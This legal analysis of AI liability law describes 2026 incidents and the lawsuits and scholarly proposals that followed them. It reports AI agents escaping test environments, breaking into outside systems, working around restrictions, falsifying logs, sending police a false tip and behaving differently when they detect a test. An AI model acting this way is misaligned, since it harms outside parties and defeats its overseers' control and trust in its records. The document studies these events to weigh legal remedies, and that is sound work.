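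The institute then replayed the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. Yet when the institute asked the model separately about such an attack, it often answered that the attack would be harmful. A tester who had only asked questions would therefore have been wrongly reassured, and a developer that relied on a written warning to the model would not have reduced the attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell how much less they would attack outside a test.

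Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes less dramatic cases, in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases it worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, The Business Times reported in *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...* (October 2026). Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

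| Date in 2026 | Event | Known beforehand | Developer's explanation | Who was harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–13 July | OpenAI agents leave a test and break into Hugging Face | Agents had reached the internet in May; alerts on 27 June and 5 July; a decade of research on reward hacking | Impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents | Hugging Face and some of its customers; users of two other services |
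| 19 July | OpenAI agents attack the company's own research systems | As above; OpenAI also knew of the attack on Hugging Face, but not who was behind it | Agents reused access that earlier agents had left behind | OpenAI |
| July | Claude Mythos 5 attacks a real software project in a UK government test | The institute had chosen to allow internet access without cyber safeguards | Anthropic called it "a severe form of dishonesty" | Nobody, according to the institute, though the model put pressure on a real maintainer |
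| Disclosed 30 July and 9 September | Claude models enter outside systems in four tests | Research on reward hacking; testers had removed the cyber safeguards on purpose | A misconfiguration, and later also recklessness by the models | The organisations whose systems the models entered |
| July, disclosed in October | Claude Haiku 4.5 sends police a false tip | Research on models that finish tasks in unintended ways | Claude tends to work around restrictions | Philadelphia police, slightly; they treated the tip as spam |

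The number of incidents each company has disclosed is a poor measure of how careful it is, since a company that searches harder will find more. The incidents also happened in testing or internal use, mostly with safeguards off, so they are weak evidence of how often commercial products do such things. American product liability law would probably not help most of the victims, because the developers hadn't sold them anything. Nobody was physically injured, so a victim would be suing over lost data and cleanup costs, which tort law protects against less strongly than physical injury.

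### California's suit against OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contains two claims, neither of them for negligence.

The first claim relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled people by saying that it tested them under strict control and constant oversight. The second claim is for public nuisance, which means interfering with rights that a community or many people share. The state argues that unsafe experiments endanger everyone who uses an internet-connected computer. The California Attorney General's Office says in the press release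 announcing the suit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from these experiments.

The state wants court orders requiring OpenAI to stop these practices and end the nuisance. It also wants restitution, the profits OpenAI made from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 loss-of-control incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would owe a total of $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. If it counted a violation for every user who read a misleading statement, the total could be enormous. The orders may matter more than the money because they could affect how OpenAI tests its models.

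California argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI's own dates support much of this argument, as do its public statements. California alleges that the company has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and unlike the extinction warnings in Florida's suit, these warnings closely match the harm that occurred.

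California also alleges that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably". This allegation is compatible with the claim that the attack was foreseeable, because the company could have expected some attack without knowing which one, though OpenAI's lawyers may well argue otherwise.

OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and Xinhua reports that it had made only 27 of these incidents public. The total is evidence of foresight only if OpenAI knew about a good share of the incidents before July. It admitted them during an investigation that began in September, after a thorough search of its past records. Some may have happened after the break-in, and OpenAI may have discovered others only through that search. The gap between 80 and 27 better supports the claim that OpenAI misled people, which does not require anyone to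 have foreseen the attack.

California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. After a subpoena on 30 September, the company allegedly supplied little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Bonta repeated in a newsletter on 22 November that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). As of early December, no court had ruled on these allegations. Even if California wins, the judgment may not settle what a victim would have to prove in a negligence case.

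### OpenAI's reply that every laboratory has the problem

According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), OpenAI responded that the state seemed to be singling it out over a problem that all the major AI laboratories have identified. The company said it had also published a detailed report, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards.

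The factual claim looks sound. In the summer, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The claim also helps OpenAI in one respect, because juries may treat common practice in an industry as evidence of reasonable care. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) notes that METR has told Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. If OpenAI did the same, a jury might be reluctant to find it careless.

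But common practice is not a complete defence, and the reply also comes close to admitting that the behaviour was foreseeable. A leading laboratory can't easily say that a problem took it by surprise if every major laboratory has identified it. How much OpenAI has conceded depends on when the others identified the problem. Anthropic found its first three cases by searching old records and published them after OpenAI's announcement, so those cases could not have warned OpenAI in June. OpenAI's admission about reward hacking is more damaging, because it covers the period before the break-in.

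A few days before California sued, four advocacy organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists further incidents, including an attempt to hack a university library and unauthorised access to an Australian government health database. The organisations allege that all five companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems.

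California says OpenAI skipped safeguards it should have used, whereas the advocacy groups say adequate safeguards don't exist. A negligence claim fits California's version better, because a jury can compare what OpenAI did with what it could have done. If the groups are right, the only careful course may have been not to run such tests, or not to build the models. Ramakrishnan's argument that releasing an uncontrollable model can itself be careless might extend that far, but judges would probably hesitate to decide in a private lawsuit whether an entire industry should stop. OpenAI can't comfortably adopt the groups' version, since it has told the public that stronger isolation and monitoring will prevent a repeat.

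### Logs and risk assessments as proof of knowledge

Lawyers recognised early that the case against OpenAI would depend on its records. By 4 August, a group of 15 state attorneys general had told the company to preserve everything related to the break-in, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). The records should also help to correct the states' errors. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, says that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model, although OpenAI says only a small number of its own staff used it.

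When OpenAI reviewed the experimental model's training, it found that cheating and out-of-bounds probing had both increased as training went on. That evidence was in its files before July, so a plaintiff could argue that a reasonable developer would have looked. The argument is plausible for a model that OpenAI was about to test for hacking ability, but developers can't be assumed to know everything in their logs. OpenAI searched millions of records with its latest methods and already knew what to look for, and Anthropic missed its fourth case even while searching for that kind of incident.

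Agents can also falsify records. Greenblatt reports that some of OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs, and noze says that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were falsified. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The reports and OpenAI's statement could both be true if several versions of the same record exist. A court would have to establish which version it had, and perhaps hear from an expert on how the company stored it.

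Companies' general statements about risk are weaker evidence. The advocacy groups cite a November filing with US securities regulators in which Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover. The filing shows that Anthropic takes the possibility of disaster seriously, but companies that sell shares have good reason to list every danger they can think of, and a warning about catastrophe wouldn't have led anyone to check a test environment for an open internet connection. The alert of 27 June is far more useful to a plaintiff because it concerned the same test and the same kind of behaviour, with agents exchanging messages and moving through the network via the package service.

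### Whether lawsuits discourage companies from looking

Nearly all the damaging dates in the Hugging Face case come from OpenAI's own report. This illustrates Ramakrishnan's worry that liability punishes companies for investigating. A company that had kept worse records or published less would be harder to sue, so OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably advise it to publish less about any future incident.

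Keeping quiet about incidents is also risky for developers. California is suing OpenAI partly for allegedly hiding incidents and misleading the public, and publishing less would have strengthened that claim. OpenAI could not have relied on secrecy anyway, because Hugging Face was investigating independently and had found traces of OpenAI's systems. Not knowing about an incident is safer for a company when no victim would notice it, as when an agent escapes and does nothing visible.

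Anthropic's behaviour is modest evidence that companies will still look for incidents. It searched hundreds of millions of transcripts, published a case that its first search had missed, and gave METR access to its records and staff for an initial eight weeks. However, journalists and state officials were already asking about such incidents, and Anthropic might have been less thorough if they had not been.

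Liability may do more to limit what outsiders learn than to stop companies from investigating. According to OpenAI's report, the security firm CrowdStrike and other experts were working for OpenAI's lawyers. Many companies arrange investigations this way after a security breach, which can let them withhold the experts' work from plaintiffs as legally privileged. OpenAI also limited what outsiders could learn by restricting METR's inquiry to a single week, whatever its reason.

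American courts generally don't let a plaintiff use repairs made after an accident to prove that the defendant was careless, partly because companies might otherwise put off repairs. A developer that tightens its test environment after a break-in therefore has some protection, but one that finds a danger in testing beforehand and carries on has much less. That seems right when the company ignored a clear result. It is harsher on a company that found hundreds of possible problems, worked through them in a sensible order and had an accident involving one near the bottom of the list. A jury would need to see the whole list to tell these companies apart, and a developer that expects to be sued may be reluctant to write one.

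## Proposals for liability without foresight

Several scholars propose liability for harm an AI system causes even if no one could have foreseen it. They disagree about who should be liable and what the injured person should have to prove.

| Proposal | Who pays | What the injured person must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | The developer | The activity is abnormally dangerous and caused the harm |
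| Vicarious liability | The developer or deployer, as if it employed the AI system | A human who did the same thing at work would have committed a wrong |
| Compensation fund or no-fault scheme | The AI industry, perhaps with help from taxpayers | An AI system caused a harm that the scheme covers |
| Compulsory insurance | An insurer, out of developers' premiums | Whatever the underlying liability rule requires |
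| Liability by reason for failure | Depends on why the system failed | The reason for the failure, which the developer's records should help to show |

### Strict liability for building dangerous models

Strict liability already applies to a person whose pet tiger injures a neighbour or whose blasting throws rubble onto a passer-by. American courts call such activities *abnormally dangerous* or *ultrahazardous*. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that the law should treat frontier AI development in much the same way. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* adds the example of nuclear waste, which stays hazardous even when everyone handling it takes every precaution.

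The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, has drafted a model bill along these lines for catastrophic harm. The institute argues that victims can't prove negligence when only a few companies have access to the evidence about design and training. It also objects that those companies use contracts to shift liability onto smaller businesses.

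Judges would find it hard to apply the doctrine to AI without a new statute. Under the American Law Institute's current test, an activity must be uncommon and must create a "foreseeable and highly significant risk" even when people take reasonable care. This form of strict liability therefore requires some foresight, though only of a general danger. Weil thinks training a frontier model is clearly uncommon because it takes enormous computing power, but he expects a dispute about the risk. Ramakrishnan replies that dangerous models will soon be common, as more companies and countries learn to build them. He adds that courts have generally applied the doctrine to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them.

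In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) wants AI companies to pay for the harm their systems cause even when they were not negligent, mainly because negligence law examines how people do things and seldom whether they should do them at all. He gives the example of an SUV driver who runs over a pedestrian. A court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. He expects judges to check similarly whether an AI company used well-established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built such a system. A company that has to pay in any case must consider both questions itself.

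The difference is greatest for dangers that nobody has imagined. Esper and Keating are right that no rule can prompt a specific precaution against such dangers, but a developer can still decide how hard to look for problems before releasing its model, and whether to release it at all.

Suppose that releasing an agent into a new field would earn $40 million, and that about one such release in twenty has caused some unexpected harm costing $1 billion. The expected harm is then $50 million. Under strict liability, the developer must pay for all of it, so releasing the agent would lose $10 million on average. Suppose also that $5 million of research would uncover half of these dangers in time to prevent them. The expected harm would fall to $25 million, and the release would earn $10 million on average after the cost of the research. The research is therefore worth paying for, even though nobody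 knows what it will find. If negligence law required only established precautions, the developer could take those, skip the research and expect to pay nothing for the harm.

Ramakrishnan denies that negligence law is so limited, because a court can find that releasing a dangerous model was itself careless. He accepts that judges ignore some choices of this kind. If a truck driver takes a longer road to the grocery store because it is prettier, few judges would let a jury weigh the view against the extra risk to pedestrians. But he thinks this is because social norms allow people to drive where they like, and no such norm allows companies to release systems that may behave dangerously. He is probably right about a chatbot that encourages suicide. Weil's prediction seems more likely to hold for a model with no record of harm, because a jury would have to decide that a useful product should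 not have existed, and judges sometimes think such decisions belong to legislators.

### When the harm is larger than the company

Strict liability gives a developer the right incentives only if the developer can afford to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a firm worth $1 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million. But the firm can't lose more than it has, so its expected liability is 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million. A precaution that costs $30 million and halves the risk would reduce the expected harm by $50 million. It would reduce the firm's expected liability by only $5 million, so a firm that cared only about money would not take it.

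Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law does better here, because a firm that takes enough care escapes liability completely instead of only making it less likely. In this example, taking enough care would save the firm the whole $10 million, not just $5 million. The firm would therefore pay for an $8 million precaution that it would skip under strict liability, but still not for the one that costs $30 million.

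The same problem affects one of Ramakrishnan's own examples, in which a developer worth $5 billion could cause $200 billion of harm. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and leaves a 1% risk, while a comprehensive one costs $200 million and leaves a 0.1% risk. The comprehensive programme would prevent an additional $1.8 billion of expected harm. But with the basic programme, the developer expects to pay only 1% of $5 billion, or $50 million, so it would not spend another $190 million to reduce that. Ramakrishnan claims only that negligence law gives the developer a significant incentive to do more, and he agrees that no form of tort liability is adequate for harms of this size. He also warns that a firm awaiting a ruinous judgment may take even bigger risks because it has little left to lose.

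In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes making developers pay for catastrophes that nearly happened. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. The drug causes 100 people $100,000 of harm each. A jury finds that using this system carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so Weil would give each injured person $20 million in punitive damages on top of their compensation.

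These punitive damages are 200 times the compensation, and Weil acknowledges that courts have been reluctant to award high multiples. Punitive damages also normally require malice or recklessness. He thinks state courts could change these rules, and legislatures certainly could. Getting the amount right would be harder. A penalty of $2 billion fully covers the risk only if every equally dangerous deployment ends in a lawsuit like this one. If only one in ten does, juries would have to award ten times as much, and the developer would have to be able to pay it.

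Nobody can estimate a 0.2% chance of catastrophe with much confidence. Weil answers that regulators have to make similar estimates, at least implicitly, and that a jury has the advantage of seeing how the system failed. He admits that his scheme works badly if small failures rarely come before a catastrophe, because a developer could then risk the catastrophe without expecting to pay for it.

### Benefits that developers do not collect

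Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that developers would pay for all the harm their models do while collecting only part of the benefit. Suppose a medical chatbot's diagnoses are worth $100 million a year to patients, who pay the developer $20 million for them, and that its reasonable but wrong diagnoses cause $30 million of harm a year. The public is much better off with the chatbot, but under strict liability the developer loses $10 million a year before paying for staff or computers, so it withdraws the product. Ramakrishnan thinks liability has probably driven some vaccines off the market in this way.

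Weil replies that governments should reward such benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes. He argues that excusing developers from paying for harm is also a kind of subsidy, but a badly targeted one. He has a point, because the more harm a developer does, the more it gains from being excused.

Ramakrishnan doubts that subsidies would solve the problem, because liability also affects how a model answers particular questions. Suppose a user asks how much of a common medicine is safe to take. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses the answer to hurt themselves, it will train the model to refuse too often. A general grant would not change that incentive. To offset it, the government would have to pay developers for useful answers to this and thousands of other kinds of question, which no agency could manage.

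Ramakrishnan has the better argument for everyday uses, but Weil's is stronger when the victims are strangers. As Weil points out, customers who dislike a product's risks can put pressure on the company by going elsewhere, but people who have no dealings with it can't. *Just Strict Liability* offers an argument based on justice instead of incentives. It says that people fail those around them when they hand over their duty of care to a machine that can't perceive or respond as a human would, and that they should therefore pay for the resulting harm even if using the machine was reasonable.

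A legislature might limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous abilities, which would exempt most medical chatbots. Ramakrishnan objects that nobody can draw the line clearly. A model that can attack a power grid by itself presumably crosses it, but a model that finds flaws in complicated software is harder to classify, because defenders need that ability as much as attackers do. He thinks judges could only decide such cases by weighing the risk against the reasons for releasing the model, which negligence law already requires. A statute could more simply draw the line by the size of the harm, but developers are least able to pay for the largest harms.

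### Treating the AI like an employee

Under *vicarious liability*, an employer must pay for the wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully and could not have foreseen the wrongs. Several scholars want to extend this rule to AI systems. But to decide whether a system was negligent, a court would ask what a careful human in its place would have foreseen and done. Vicarious liability therefore helps most when a system does something plainly wrong that its owner could not have predicted.

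Weil helped to design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that uses part of this idea. Weil gives the example of a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends fraudulent emails, steals people's identities and covers its tracks. The user was careful, and the victims may be unable to name a precaution that the developer should have taken. Under the bill, the developer would have to pay if the victims proved that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human did it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model had intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. A jury could presume that the agent meant to deceive if it would infer the same of a human from similar conduct. According to FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025), a Senate committee recommended in March 2025 that the bill be held for further study.

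Related bills in the state's lower house protect developers from claims about poor performance. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025) gives a developer a defence against strict liability if its model merely fell short of what the user expected, and a human who acted the same way would not have committed negligence, an intentional tort or a crime. *H 8052* (2026) makes this an "absolute defense" that also covers existing common law. Such a bill could leave some victims worse off. If a model made a mistake that a careful human could also have made, its developer might defeat a negligence claim that it would lose today for carelessly skipping tests.

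Ramakrishnan thinks the comparison with employees fails in several cases. Suppose an agent is buying supplies for a party and defrauds a stranger in an unrelated conversation. Employers generally don't have to pay for wrongs so far removed from the job. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the copies no longer work for the developer. Or suppose a model tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat. A court could call the model negligent if it made this up. But if it relied on a faulty database that its developer had supplied, it might have behaved reasonably, in which case the developer would escape vicarious liability for its own mistake.

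A court could instead compare a model's error rate with that of human professionals. But once most doctors use the same diagnostic model, the court would largely be comparing the model with itself. And if a general-purpose assistant accidentally burns down a house, it is hard to think of a suitable group of humans to compare it with.

Yao uses the comparison more selectively. Employers aren't liable for harm an employee causes after leaving their assigned work to pursue business of their own, which lawyers call a *frolic*. He compares this to an agent that changes its own goals without checking with the user, and he would use the log of their interaction to find where the agent departed from the agreed task. In one of his examples, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay about $31,000 for a corporate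 sponsorship. A log can show that nobody asked him about the sponsorship, but it may not settle whether he had authorised it, since a broad instruction can plausibly cover many ways of carrying it out.

Ramakrishnan accepts that vicarious liability has one advantage over negligence law, which usually gives no compensation for purely financial loss or emotional distress. Someone defrauded by an AI agent may therefore have no negligence claim, even against a careless developer, but would have a claim if the law treated the fraud as the developer's own. Ramakrishnan would rather fill this gap by giving developers a duty to take care that their agents don't do things that would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a human did them. The victim would still have to show that the developer was careless, although Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would make this easier.

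### Compensation funds and compulsory insurance

A fund can pay injured people without anyone first deciding who did wrong. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2019) proposes guarantee schemes, funded at least partly by the AI industry and modelled on those that protect customers when a financial firm fails. The schemes would cover people whose lawsuits have little chance because the conduct or the type of damage was unforeseeable, or because suing would be too expensive or complicated. Other claims would still go to court. Erdélyi and Erdélyi prefer this to strict liability, which they consider too punitive and likely to discourage innovation.

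Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, goes further for certain kinds of AI. He proposes a federal statute modelled on workers' compensation, which pays injured employees fixed benefits without requiring them to prove fault. An administrative body would decide claims, and victims could no longer sue under state tort law for harms the statute covers. He excludes financial and legal AI and would mostly keep existing rules on negligence and professional duties for them. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, likewise want different rules for different uses of AI.

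Funds can weaken the incentive to be careful. If ten developers contribute equally and one of them could prevent $50 million of harm, doing so would save it only $5 million in contributions. Fund managers can reduce this problem by charging more to developers whose models cause more claims, but a new model has no claims record. Ramakrishnan also asks why a public scheme should cover only injuries caused by AI, when people hurt in other ways need the money just as much. He thinks such a scheme may make sense as part of wider economic reforms if AI causes mass unemployment.

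Insurance can preserve developers' incentive to be careful if insurers price the risk correctly. Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for models with more dangerous abilities. In the insolvency example, the firm would have to insure against the full $10 billion, and a fair premium would be $100 million plus the insurer's costs. Spending $30 million to halve the risk would cut the premium by $50 million, so the firm would take the precaution. A developer could not release its model unless it found affordable cover or raised enough money to cover the risk itself.

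The insurer would have to know that the precaution halves the risk, which is hard when nobody has seen the harm before. Ramakrishnan doubts that insurers can price the risks of a model that people can use for almost anything. He cites a 2012 California case in which the court refused to make manufacturers strictly liable for other companies' products used with their own, partly because they probably couldn't insure against "unknowable risks and hazards". Anthropic's warning to investors suggests that there may be no insurer for the largest harms. A legislature would then have to exempt developers, cap the required cover or accept that some models will never be released.

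The United States capped liability for nuclear accidents in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Plant operators buy a limited amount of insurance, and the public in effect bears the risk of anything worse. Weil opposes a similar cap for AI. He thinks regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe without relying on liability, but nobody knows how to make very capable AI systems safe, so he wants developers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes. A cap would help to compensate victims, but it would remove developers' incentive to prevent those outcomes.

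### Liability according to why the system failed

*Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, proposes basing liability on the cause of each failure. It argues that AI systems make unusual and sometimes unforeseeable errors, which existing legal categories fit badly because they depend on foreseeability. Under the proposal, developers would have to keep good records of *provenance*, meaning where they got the parts of their systems and how they put them together.

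Tracing a failure to its source could work well in a simple case. If an agent recommended a dangerous dose because a supplier had mislabelled some of its training data, an investigator with good records could trace the error to the supplier. The court would not have to ask whether anyone could have predicted that dose. But records of how developers built a model don't necessarily explain what it does. The researchers who discovered emergent misalignment knew exactly what data they had used, and the result still surprised them. When nobody can find the reason for a failure, courts need a default rule about who pays, and that rule might decide many of the hardest cases.

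The proposal also depends on developers keeping records that could be used against them. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) makes an optimistic case that documenting how a company manages risk can both improve safety and reduce costs, and that voluntary AI standards already have legal force because courts judge companies by reasonable practice. A developer that expects good records to help it win will want to keep them, but one that suspects its records would show carelessness needs some other reason, such as a rule that it loses if the records are missing.

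### Rules before the harm

Ramakrishnan wants a law that makes developers look for and reduce their risks under outside supervision, because lawsuits may discourage them from investigating and they can't pay for the largest harms. In 2024 he wrote that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous abilities had not yet appeared, but he now says they are emerging.

Ramakrishnan also suggests ways for legislatures to strengthen liability. They could impose extra damages on developers that failed to look for a harm, disclose it, or hire independent evaluators. They could also make directors personally liable after a catastrophe if their company had not used a precaution that a comparable developer was using. Personal liability would give each company a reason to watch what the others do, and directors would risk their own money even if the company became insolvent.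 He still doubts that these measures would be enough.

Weil answers that officials understand frontier models less well than the companies building them. He argues that developers who expect to pay for the harm they cause will probably take precautions that are clearly worth the cost, even if no rule requires them. Rules also give a company little reason to do more than they require, which is a serious weakness when nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems safe. In his later article, he adds that legislators would have to agree on how dangerous AI is before writing strict rules, whereas liability grows with the harm that occurs. His argument assumes that developers can pay, so his proposal also needs punitive damages and compulsory insurance.

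Weil accepts that liability has other limits. It can't easily reach developers in other countries, and AI companies may be unable to protect their models from foreign governments' hackers. It also can't deal with some indirect harms. For example, if one company publishes a model that helps its rivals catch up, and another company then rushes out a dangerous product, no court would hold the first company liable. He would use regulation to fill such gaps.

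In practice, Ramakrishnan and Weil are closer than this suggests. Ramakrishnan would keep lawsuits even under strong regulation, in case the regulators turn out to be incompetent or too close to the industry. Weil's compulsory insurance would prevent the release of some models, much as a licensing system would. They mainly disagree about who should judge a model's danger beforehand. Ramakrishnan prefers officials or independent experts, while Weil prefers insurers, who lose money when they are wrong. Dickinson would be wary of both proposals because he thinks rules written for a new technology soon become outdated and are hard to update.

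### Two of the schemes applied to the solvent

If the law treated the agent as the solvent firm's employee, the agent would have been acting within its job, since the firm had asked it to design a solvent. The worker would have to show that a human chemist who did the same would have been careless. A chemist who called the compound safe without any evidence probably would be, but one who said that somebody still had to test it with gloves probably would not, so the result could depend on whether the agent's report included that warning. The worker could more easily prove that the firm itself should have tested the solvent.

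Under Rhode Island's SB 358, a claimant who argues that an AI agent's developer should have expected an injury would probably recover nothing from the developer. She would have to prove that the developer could not reasonably have foreseen the agent's wrongful conduct, which would undermine her argument.

One advantage of a no-fault scheme is that the injured machine shop worker would not have to prove that anyone was careless. She probably has a no-fault claim already, because in the United States workers' compensation from her employer would normally cover her medical bills and part of her lost wages. A fund for AI injuries would help her mainly if it also paid for losses that workers' compensation leaves out, such as pain.

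To claim from the fund, she would have to persuade the administrators that an AI system caused her injury. The agent designed the compound, but the firm decided to sell it untested. If they accepted her claim, a colleague with the same injury from a solvent designed by a human chemist would get nothing from the fund. If the scheme replaced ordinary lawsuits for the harms it covered, as Logue proposes, she would give up a strong negligence claim against the firm in exchange for a fixed payment. The firm would then pay little for having skipped the glove test, unless the administrators raised its contributions afterwards.
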